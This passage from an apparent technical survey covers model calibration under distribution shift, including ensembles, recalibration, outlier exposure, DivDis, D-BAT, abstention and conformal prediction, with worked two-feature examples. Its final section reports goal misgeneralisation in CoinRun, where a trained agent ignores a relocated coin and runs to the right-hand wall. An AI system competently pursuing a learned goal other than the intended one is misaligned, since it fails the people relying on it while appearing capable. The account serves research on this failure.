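| Predictor | Accuracy, pool | ECE, pool | Accuracy, test | ECE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, or colour-only plus shape-only (logits added) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.641 |
| Colour-only and shape-only (probabilities averaged) | 0.85 | 0.131 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| ERM and shape-only (probabilities averaged) | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.75 | 0.470 |
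| Shape-only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Averaging ERM with the shape-only model restores the test accuracy of 0.75, because the shape-only model is slightly more confident when the features conflict. The average is still poorly calibrated. When the features agree, its confidence is 0.847 but it is right 25% of the time, and when they conflict, its confidence is 0.548 but it is right 96% of the time.

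Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy on eleven natural shifts, such as satellite images from new regions and photographs instead of sketches. Averaging the calibrated predictions of the standard and robust models gave 74.5% accuracy under shift, compared with 72.3% for the robust models and 65.2% for the standard models. It also gave the highest accuracy in distribution, at 90.3%. On three other datasets where a spurious correlation reverses, including Waterbirds, the standard models averaged 61% and the robust models 83%. The reported averages imply about 75% for the combination, which is between the two, as the theory predicts. Choosing the two models' weights by in-distribution accuracy gave lower accuracy under shift than calibrating the models and weighting them equally.

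### Tests on natural shifts

Ovadia and colleagues tested image models on artificial corruptions, and results from such tests do not always carry over to natural shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. They combined five training losses with ten ways of recalibrating after training.

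For single models, adding unrelated images to the calibration set was the most effective step. The team added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary held-out images, and labelled each photograph with equal probabilities for all classes. Temperature scaling with these images did at least as well under shift as a newer method designed to handle shift. Once the team had accounted for the extra images, the choice of recalibration method made no significant difference.

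The textures did not need to resemble the task's images, which suggests that they work mainly by lowering confidence across the board. Take a two-class network with a confidence of 0.881 and an accuracy of 88.1% on 1,000 held-out images, and suppose it is equally confident on 100 textures. The best confidence for the combined set is

$$\frac{1000\times0.881+100\times0.5}{1100}=0.846,$$

which requires a temperature of 1.17. If a shift lowers accuracy to 80% and leaves confidence as it was, the adjustment reduces the overconfidence from 8 percentage points to 5. In distribution, the network is now underconfident by 3.5 points.

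Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off on several datasets, where better calibration under shift came with worse calibration in distribution. They also saw it when they changed the training loss. One of their losses combines label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly smaller number, with a term that favours spread-out predictions. Without recalibration, this loss gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for networks trained from scratch, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary log loss. After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than log loss.

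Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off during training. Their method computes the gradient of the main loss on a mixture of ordinary and blurred images, and the gradient of the calibration error on the ordinary images alone. If a step along the main gradient would raise the calibration error, the method removes the component that would raise it. For example, a main gradient of (3, −1) and a calibration gradient of (0, 1) conflict in the second coordinate, so the step uses (3, 0). For small steps, this does not increase the calibration error on the ordinary training images, but there is no such guarantee for new images. Memorisation can also weaken the constraint, as it does CLOvE's penalty. The method needs no data from the new setting, and teams can recalibrate the network afterwards as usual.

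Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration both in distribution and under shift, whichever recalibration method they used. Each ensemble combined three networks drawn at random from those already trained, so its members could differ in architecture. Recalibrating the members before averaging gave better calibration under shift than recalibrating the average, but worse calibration in distribution. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which calibrating the members did not help, but those members differed mostly in their random starting weights.

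The two-feature example shows how the order of averaging and recalibration can matter. Averaging the calibrated colour-only and shape-only models gives a predictor that is underconfident by 13 percentage points on the pool (see the table above). Isotonic regression on the average removes this underconfidence and turns the average into the ERM predictor. The ECE then falls from 0.131 to zero on the pool but rises from 0.525 to 0.641 at test, so the underconfidence that was an error in distribution had partly protected calibration under shift. Averaging may also explain why adding textures often made ensembles worse, since both lower confidence.

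Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, gave the best results overall. Fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the recalibration method. Size does not explain this advantage, because calibration tended to get worse with size among networks trained from scratch, and a pretrained network was better calibrated than the same architecture trained from scratch.

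Recalibration still helped these pretrained models under shift, but some are overconfident and others underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that several recent image classifiers were underconfident in distribution, and temperature scaling raises the confidence of such models. Suppose a two-class model is 86% accurate with a confidence of 77% on every case. Under a shift, its accuracy falls to 66% and its confidence to 67%, so it is almost calibrated without correction. The temperature that corrects it in distribution, 0.67, raises its confidence under the shift to 74%, which is 8 points too high. A team that expects a shift should therefore check whether a model is overconfident or underconfident before recalibrating it.

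### Correcting with unlabelled data from the new setting

A hospital usually has scans long before it has confirmed diagnoses. Importance weighting uses such unlabelled inputs to make the old labelled data resemble the new population. It fits the temperature to a weighted loss,

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T),y_i\big),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

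where $z_i$ holds the logits of labelled example $i$. To estimate the weights, one can train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. With equally many of each, an input that the classifier considers new with probability $r$ gets the weight $r/(1-r)$.

In the earlier example, a score of 0.8 covers two groups of patients with different disease rates. Weighting the old patients to match the new hospital's mix of the two groups changes their disease rate from 0.80 to 0.68, the true rate at the new hospital, without using any diagnoses from there.

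Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, and the two-feature example violates it. Inputs whose features agree get a weight of 0.44, and inputs whose features conflict get 2.15. But the ERM predictor's probabilities already match the label frequencies for each combination of features in the old data, so the best temperature remains 1 under any weighting.

Large weights cause a second difficulty, because a few examples dominate the sum. If the old and new inputs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart, 1,000 weighted examples are worth roughly 368 unweighted ones. At a distance of 2 they are worth 18, and at a distance of 3 less than one. Images from two hospitals can differ even more, since a network can often identify which hospital an image came from almost without error.

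*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a method that avoids these weights. The method adds a second output layer that estimates the true label probabilities from the old data. At each confidence level, training then penalises any difference between the average estimate on the old inputs and the average estimate on the new ones. The table gives the ECE of a small network, LeNet-5, on one digit dataset after training on two others. TransCal is the importance-weighted method, and PseudoCal blends examples to create a substitute for labelled data from the new setting.

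| New dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 27.3% | 27.7% | 26.9% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| USPS (postal digits) | 22.9% | 22.7% | 21.8% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.9% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 52.4% | 21.5% |

Temperature scaling on the old data changed almost nothing, and importance weighting added little for this network. Weighting helped more for two larger networks on house numbers, lowering the ECE from 68.2% to 59.4% and from 80.8% to 72.9%. The new method did best in all three rows, but an ECE of 21.5% is still large. Calibration with labels from the house numbers lowered it to 1.0%.

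The new method also depends on covariate shift and on a second output layer trained only on old labels. For the ERM predictor in the two-feature example, a perfect second layer would estimate 0.944 and 0.654 at the two confidence levels in both settings. The penalty is then already zero, so training does not correct the predictor.

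## Training models to hedge

A model hedges when it spreads probability across several answers because the training data do not determine which is correct. ERM does not encourage this, because inputs that never occur in training do not affect the loss. One remedy is to train the model to have low confidence on inputs that stand in for unfamiliar ones. Another is to train several models that fit the data in different ways and average their predictions, which lowers confidence where the models disagree.

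### Low confidence on noise

The usual objective adds a term for the stand-in inputs $x'$ to the log loss on the training data:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{stand-in}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big],$$

where $f_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The second term is lowest when all $K$ probabilities are equal. With ten classes its minimum is 2.30, and it rises to 4.15 if the network gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

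Hein and colleagues used noise images as stand-ins and penalised the logarithm of the largest probability, which is also lowest when all probabilities are equal. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, and then blurred it. Half of each training batch was noise. They call this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

A network trained with CEDA can still be very confident on images that differ only slightly from the noise. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image $Z$ for the image with the highest confidence, and penalises the confidence there:

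$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\ \max_k\ \log f_k(u)\Big].$$

The search may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
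| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Both methods reduced confidence on noise to the minimum without raising the test error. They also made the networks less confident on house numbers, but not on CIFAR-100 or classrooms, whose structure is closer to that of the training photographs. ACET at best delays, and does not remove, the growth in confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs scaled up without limit. The median factor by which they had to multiply a random image to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8 to 45 for the CIFAR-10 network, but stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

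### Real images as stand-ins

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the noise with real data. For CIFAR networks, they used a collection of small images from the web, excluding any also in CIFAR. They fine-tuned trained networks for ten passes with the objective above and $\lambda=0.5$. They suggest using the class frequencies as the target instead of equal probabilities when some classes are more common than others. That target is the optimal constant solution, so outlier exposure directly trains networks to make the cautious predictions that Kang and colleagues often observed without it.

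To test the method, the team flagged every image on which the network's confidence fell below a threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images. The method cut the share of ordinary test images flagged by mistake from 34.9% to 9.5% for the CIFAR-10 network, and from 62.7% to 38.5% for the CIFAR-100 network. These are averages over several kinds of unfamiliar image, none of which the team had used for training. In a test on text, the team used Wikipedia sentences as stand-ins for unfamiliar text, and the share of ordinary newsgroup posts that a classifier flagged by mistake fell from 42.4% to 4.9%, at a threshold that caught 90% of unfamiliar texts.

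The stand-ins need not resemble the unfamiliar inputs closely. A network that reads house numbers learned from natural photographs to reject emoji and icons. However, the choice of stand-ins still matters:

- When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to training images and used these as stand-ins, the network memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting other unfamiliar images.
- Variety helped up to a point. For a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved when the stand-ins came from 30 classes instead of ten, but hardly improved beyond that.
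- A network that recognises 365 types of scene gained nothing on photographs of 69 other types. It flagged 87.3% of ordinary images by mistake before the training and 87.5% after it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration on test sets that were half ordinary images and half unfamiliar ones, counting every answer on an unfamiliar image as wrong. After temperature scaling, a version of the ECE was 12.6% for the CIFAR-10 network without outlier exposure and 5.6% with it. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered it from 11.3% to 6.5%. Under this rule, the right confidence for an unfamiliar image is zero, but the highest softmax probability can't fall below $1/K$, so they also tried rescaling confidence from the range $1/K$ to 1 to the range 0 to 1. This lowered the CIFAR-10 figure further, to 4.1%. These values depend on the equal mix, and a team rarely knows what share of its inputs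 will be unfamiliar.

Training for equal probabilities may discard useful information. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school bus shown to a network that knows cats, dogs and trucks. Equal probabilities ignore the fact that a bus looks more like a truck than a cat. *AOE* instead uses the network's own prediction at a higher temperature as the target, and learns the temperature during training. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and a temperature of 3 softens these to 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. Wan and colleagues report that this reduces the share of ordinary images flagged by mistake by 0.6 to 9.1 percentage points compared with outlier exposure, depending on the dataset. Although this improves detection, it could worsen calibration, because a softened target leaves more confidence in a wrong answer than equal probabilities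 do.

### Blends of training images

A team without a suitable collection can construct stand-ins from its own training data. Tang and colleagues blend pairs of dissimilar training images, and choose the pairs by optimal transport, the cheapest way of moving one distribution onto another. Their method has four steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns each training image into a short vector.
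2. The team draws random points from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and assigns each point to one of the vectors. The assignment gives every vector an equal share of the points and keeps the average squared distance as small as possible. The points that share a vector form a cell.
3. At the border between two cells, the assignment jumps from one vector to the other. The team keeps the borders where the two vectors point in the most different directions.
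4. For each of these borders, the method mixes the two vectors and decodes the mixture into an image. The proportions depend on the distances from a new random point to the centres of the two cells. If the distances are 1 and 3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

These images combine features of dissimilar training images, so the correct class is unclear. They make up half of each training batch, and their training target gives every class equal probability. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks from the paper.

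| Measure | Ordinary training | ACET | Outlier exposure | Optimal-transport blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Confidence on house numbers | 84.2% | 82.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |
| Confidence on CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| Confidence on classrooms | 77.2% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 30.4% |

The blends reduced confidence most in all three rows, including on the CIFAR-100 photographs, where noise had no effect. They also raised the test error, although Tang and colleagues describe the method as not sacrificing accuracy. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, the error rose from 23.0% to 27.7% while mean confidence on test images rose from 83.0% to 83.9%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy on those images grew from 6 to nearly 12 percentage points. The same network's confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs also rose, from 56.3% to 61.9%.

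Results for the same method vary widely between papers, so a team would have to measure the effect on its own network. For example, ACET left confidence on house numbers at 82% here, but reduced it to 26% in Hein and colleagues' experiments.

### Misleading cues that look familiar

Low-confidence training works only on inputs that the network can distinguish from its training data, and it can't distinguish the test inputs in the two-feature example. Training with noise or unrelated photographs as stand-ins for shifted inputs therefore doesn't change the ideal ERM predictor's outputs on these inputs, and its test ECE stays at 0.641.

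Even the best possible stand-ins help only a little. Suppose a team has as many unlabelled images from the test environment as it has training images, and uses them as stand-ins with $\lambda=0.5$. For each combination of features, the best output is then a weighted average of the label frequency in the pool and 0.5. When the features conflict, which happens in 32.5% of the pool and 70% of the test images, the confidence is

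$$\frac{0.325\times0.654+0.5\times0.7\times0.5}{0.325+0.5\times0.7}=0.574.$$

When they agree, the confidence is 0.864. The predictor still follows colour, so its test accuracy stays at 10% and its ECE falls only to 0.561. As with temperature scaling, the ECE stays above 0.40 however large $\lambda$ is.

Stand-ins that contain the cue without the object might help more. For example, photographs of empty lakes could train a network not to answer "waterbird" on the basis of water alone. But the team would have to know the spurious feature in advance to choose such images.

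A network that relies on one feature may discard the others, which is part of why it is hard to train models to hedge. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, point out that classifiers tend to discard information they do not need to tell the classes apart, even though it could reveal that an input is unfamiliar. For example, if a network relies on colour and ignores shape, a conflict between the two cannot lower its confidence.

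### Keeping several hypotheses

If all the cows in a training set stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background will both fit the data perfectly, but they will disagree about a cow in the desert. Stuart Armstrong and the company Aligned AI call this problem "concept extrapolation": extending a concept to cases where features that always occurred together in training no longer occur together.

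Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, or heads, to represent the competing classifiers. Their method, DivDis, uses labelled training data and unlabelled images from the new setting. It minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first sum is the log loss of each head on the training data. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one prediction carries no information about the other. The third keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that no head makes the same prediction for every image.

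A head that always gives the opposite answer to another still uses the same feature, so rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough. Penalising mutual information between heads rules out this solution, because for two equally common labels it is 0.69 nats whether the heads always agree or always disagree. It is only 0.08 nats for a head that follows colour and one that follows shape in the test environment of the two-feature example.

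To select one of DivDis's heads, the team then labels the few unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that is right most often. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird was on its usual background, but the unlabelled images included birds on unusual backgrounds. With two heads and 16 labels, worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Selecting the better member of such an ensemble gave 36.0%, so the labels were useful only because DivDis's training had produced an accurate head to select.

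On Camelyon17, DivDis was 90.4% accurate at a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. On the ordinary CelebA data, where the spurious correlation has exceptions, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a method that trains a second time with more weight on the first network's errors. But that method needed labelled groups to choose its settings, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6% without them.

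### Disagreement between separate networks

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, obtain disagreement by training networks one after another. The first network $h_1$ is an ordinary one. The second, $h_2$, minimises its training loss plus $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty on unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty is

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big),$$

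where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities for the same class. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the networks give different answers if each draws its answer at random from its own prediction. If $p_1=0.9$, the penalty is 1.71 when $p_2$ is also 0.9, and 0.20 when $p_2$ is 0.1.

The method, called D-BAT, provably finds the second feature in a simple case. In that case, colour and shape both match the label perfectly in training, and the first model uses only colour. When the features conflict, the second model can disagree with the first only by giving the label that shape indicates. Since shape also fits all the training data, the second model predicts from shape on all inputs. The average of the two models gives a probability of 0.5 whenever the features conflict.

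The table gives test accuracy for single networks. For D-BAT, we show whichever of the two networks had the higher validation accuracy. In the first two rows, an easy feature matches the label perfectly in training and is random at test.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 12.3% (27.1%) | 90.2% | 90.1% |
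| Digits joined to cars or trucks | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

The figure in brackets is the baseline for the last column, where the task has only five digits. For cars and trucks, most of the gain disappeared when the unlabelled images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats.

Pagliardini and colleagues also measured the confidence of four-network ensembles on CIFAR-100, after training them on five CIFAR-10 classes with the other five as unlabelled images. Many of the ordinary ensemble's predictions had confidence above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's were below 0.7. D-BAT's accuracy on the five known classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble. The team calls D-BAT better calibrated, but the test is closer to those for outlier exposure. It shows low confidence on unfamiliar objects, and does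 not compare confidence with accuracy under a shift where one of the answers is correct.

The method can also fail by introducing a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to distinguish from the training images, the second network can give the same answers as the first on training images and the opposite answers on unlabelled ones, without learning a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It could matter for chest X-rays from different hospitals, which networks easily distinguish.

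### Hedging in the two-feature example

Both methods are designed for training data that several predictors fit about equally well. In the two-feature example, however, the shape-only predictor has a much higher log loss on the pool than the ERM predictor, so a method that accepts only near-optimal predictors would reject it. Lee and colleagues note that the heads in their method will not differ if only one function achieves a low training loss. D-BAT is motivated by the assumption that some predictor is optimal both in training and at test, which does not hold in this example.

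Suppose a team obtains a colour-only and a shape-only predictor anyway, each calibrated on the pool, with confidences of 0.85 and 0.75. Averaging their predictions gives a confidence of 0.80 when the features agree. When they conflict, the average gives the colour-only predictor's answer a probability of (0.85 + 0.25)/2 = 0.55. The table compares this average with other predictors in the test environment. The D-BAT rows assume unlimited data, equally many unlabelled test images and $\alpha=1$, with the ERM predictor as the first model.

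| Predictor | Confidence when features agree | Confidence when they conflict | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.641 |
| ERM with test images as stand-ins | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.561 |
| Average of colour-only and shape-only | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Average of ERM and D-BAT's second model | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.503 |
| D-BAT's second model | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.365 |
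| Shape-only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

When colour and shape indicate different labels, averaging the colour-only and shape-only predictors brings the confidence close to 0.5, though the label indicated by colour is right only 3.6% of the time. When the features agree, both predictors give the same answer, and their average is 80% confident in an answer that is right 25% of the time. Only a predictor that treats colour as evidence for the opposite label would give a different answer in these cases. Such a predictor is 15% accurate on the training pool, so any method that requires a good fit to the training data would reject it.

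Averaging does better when the spurious feature becomes uninformative than when it reverses. If colour is right half the time, the average has an ECE of 0.175, compared with 0.299 for ERM. When the features agree, the average's confidence of 0.80 is close to its accuracy of 0.75, and most of the remaining calibration error comes from cases where they conflict.

A few labels can help more than averaging if the team has the right predictors to choose from. In the test environment, shape is right in 96% of the conflicts, so one labelled conflict will usually identify the shape-only predictor, whose test ECE is zero. In an environment like the training pool, colour is right in 65% of the conflicts, so a single label would point to the less accurate predictor about a third of the time.

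## Abstaining and asking for help

When a wrong answer is worse than no answer, a model can abstain by declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Abstaining doesn't improve the model's answers, and it relies on the model's confidence, which a distribution shift can distort.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs 4 and abstaining earns 0. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

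$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-4)=5p-4,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. The model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds 0.8 and abstain otherwise. If a wrong answer costs $c$, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$, so a cost of 19 would require a confidence of 0.95. The rule gives the best decisions when confidence equals the true probability of being right.

In the two-feature example, the ERM predictor answers only when shape and colour agree. Its confidence is then 0.944, which implies an expected reward of 0.72 per answer. The average reward matches this in the training pool, but at test only 25% of these answers are right and the average falls to −2.75. The table gives average rewards over all cases, including abstentions. Its last row is for the predictor that treats colour as evidence for the opposite label.

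| Predictor | Share answered, pool | Reward, pool | Share answered, test | Reward, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, always answers | 100% | 0.25 | 100% | −3.50 |
| ERM with the 0.8 threshold | 67.5% | 0.49 | 30% | −0.83 |
| Shape-only with the 0.8 threshold | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Calibrated for the test environment, 0.8 threshold | 32.5% | −0.74 | 70% | 0.58 |

Abstaining prevents most of the ERM predictor's losses at test time, because the predictor is least confident when the features conflict, which is also when it is most often wrong. It still loses on the cases it answers. The predictor would abstain on every case only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 17.

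The shape-only predictor always has a confidence of 0.75, so it never answers. Abstaining is right because answering would earn −0.25 per case, but it forgoes the 0.49 that ERM earns in the training pool. The shape-only predictor does better than ERM if more than 37% of cases come from the test environment. With a penalty of 2 per wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering falls to 0.67, so the shape-only predictor answers every case and earns 0.25 in every environment. ERM then earns 0.56 in the pool and −0.38 at test.

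### What selective prediction does to groups

Researchers call this setting selective prediction, and judge a model by the share of cases it answers and its accuracy on those cases. When the ERM predictor answers only the cases it is more confident about, its accuracy rises from 85% to 94% in the pool and from 10% to 25% on the test cases, so its confidence still ranks the test cases usefully. But a team that chose the threshold to get 94% accuracy in the pool would get 25% on the test cases.

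Abstaining can also widen the gap between groups. In Jones and colleagues' MultiNLI experiment, it widened the gap between the two worst groups from 12 to 20 percentage points.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Each prediction has a margin, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The size of the margin measures confidence. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers only when the size of the margin exceeds 1.

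| Average margin in the group | Accuracy on all cases | Share answered | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 33% | 65% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 34% | 29% |

Abstaining raises accuracy more in some groups than in others, and it lowers accuracy in groups where most answers are wrong, because the most confident answers there are wrong even more often. A spurious feature can cause this, as it did for the worst group on CelebA. A team that sets one threshold for all groups should therefore check the accuracy of the remaining answers in each group.

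### Training a network to predict rewards

The drift towards a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs can itself lead to abstention if the constant is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this with the rewards above. They trained networks to predict the reward of each action, with one output per class and one for abstaining, and had each network take the action with the highest predicted reward.

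CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. Naming a class without looking at the image earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, while abstaining earns 0, so the optimal constant solution for a reward network is to abstain. An ordinary classifier learns the best action for each training image, which is always to name the correct class. Its optimal constant solution puts no probability on abstaining, so it keeps naming classes however far its predictions drift.

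The team compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and two datasets where the test images show new subtypes of the training classes. As the shift grew, the reward networks abstained more often, while the ordinary classifiers almost never did. Both earned similar rewards on the training distribution, but the reward networks did increasingly better than the classifiers under shift. They also came fairly close to an "oracle", a classifier that the team calibrated on labelled data from the shifted distribution and gave the best confidence threshold.

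The comparison favours the reward networks, because the ordinary classifiers had no threshold. A ten-class classifier that has drifted all the way to the constant has a confidence of 10%, so it would also abstain under the 0.8 rule. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best for selective prediction. They intended it to show how the choice of loss affects decisions on unfamiliar inputs.

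The constant answer that a reward network drifts to on unfamiliar inputs is not always cautious. In the NIH chest X-rays, 98.8% of images show no pneumonia, so always answering "healthy" earns an average reward of 5 × 0.988 − 4 = 0.94. A reward network that drifted to this constant would call every unfamiliar scan healthy. Abstaining would be the better constant only if the penalty for missing a case of pneumonia were more than 82 times the reward for a right answer.

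Reward prediction does not help in the two-feature example. With unlimited data, a reward network learns the value $5q-4$ for an answer that is right with probability $q$ in the pool. It makes the same decisions as the ERM predictor with a threshold, so it earns the same −0.83 per case at test.

### Sets of answers

A model that is unsure between two diagnoses can name both instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into sets of answers, and guarantees that a set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

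To get 90% coverage from 99 labelled held-out examples, one takes the probability the classifier gave each example's correct class and sorts these values from highest to lowest. The 90th value is the cutoff. If it is 0.15, the set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for three diseases gets a set containing the first two.

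The guarantee holds because, if the new example comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, the probability the classifier assigns to its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. This is true even for a badly calibrated classifier, although a poor classifier needs larger sets. Under a distribution shift, the places are no longer equally likely, so the guarantee fails.

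Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, calibrated several methods to 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same objects, the method described above covered the correct class only 38% of the time. Another method, which adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a cutoff, covered it 64% of the time. Methods that produced smaller sets tended to lose more coverage. Coverage also fell from 90% to 68% when a network had learned classes such as "domestic cat" from some breeds and was tested on others.

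In the two-feature example, the ERM predictor needs a cutoff of 0.346 to reach 90% coverage on the pool. Its sets then contain one label when the features agree and both labels when they conflict. Coverage is 96% in the pool and 77.5% at test. Sets with both labels raise the test figure because they are always correct, but they give the user no information. Only 25% of the single-label sets at test are correct.

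### Two repairs for conformal sets

Yilmaz and Heckel propose adjusting the cutoff with unlabelled inputs from the new setting. For 90% coverage, their method finds the confidence level that 10% of the new inputs fall below. If this is 0.3, and only 4% of the old inputs fall below it, the method calibrates for 96% coverage on the old data, with the aim of getting 90% on the new. It also makes a second estimate from the most confident inputs and uses the higher of the two coverage levels. On several shifts from ImageNet, this closed much of the gap in coverage, and in some cases nearly all of it.

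No method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled data under every shift, so Yilmaz and Heckel prove a coverage result for one particular shift. In their model, an invariant feature always determines the label, and a spurious feature matches the label with a probability that changes between settings. For a logistic regression that uses both features, coverage after the adjustment approaches the target as the samples grow, provided the permitted error rate is below the classifier's error rate on the old data.

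The invariant feature is never wrong in this model. If the classifier treats the spurious feature as evidence for the label it usually indicates, it makes errors only when the two features conflict, so a change in the distribution of confidence can show how many more errors to expect. In the two-feature example, however, shape is wrong a quarter of the time, and the classifier can be highly confident when shape and colour are both wrong. If ties in confidence are broken at random, the adjustment requires 95.6% coverage on the pool. The original sets already exceed this, so they don't change and test coverage stays at 77.5%. Weighting the old examples to match the new inputs guarantees coverage under covariate shift if the weights are exact, but here it also leaves the cutoff at 0.346.

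A small labelled sample from the new setting allows a stronger repair. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) divide the sample in two. They train an "audit model" on one half to predict whether the old classifier's answer is right. With two classes, they use the audit model's estimate $\hat r(x)$ as the probability of the old classifier's answer, and $1-\hat r(x)$ as the probability of the other answer. They then calibrate the prediction sets on the other half.

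The coverage guarantee holds however poor the audit model is, because the calibration examples come from the new setting. A good audit model improves how coverage is distributed across cases. Zhou and colleagues describe a classifier that has memorised 90% of a population and can reach 90% coverage by being right about everyone it has seen and wrong about everyone else. A second version of their method therefore calibrates separately for cases where the audit model predicts that the classifier is reliable and cases where it does not. This version's guarantee for the groups with actual high or low reliability weakens as the audit model misclassifies more cases.

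With enough labels from the test environment of the two-feature example, an audit model would learn how rarely the ERM predictor is right there. Reversing the ERM predictor's answers gives the predictor in the last row of the table of rewards. That predictor is 90% accurate, so it can meet an 89% coverage target with one label in every prediction set.

### Confident pursuit of the wrong goal

A system that acts can make the same kind of error over a long series of decisions. In CoinRun, a video game for testing learning algorithms, an agent has to jump over walls and gaps and avoid enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) placed the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still jumping and dodging competently.

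In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. The coin's position acts like a spurious feature because "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" earn the same reward on every training level.

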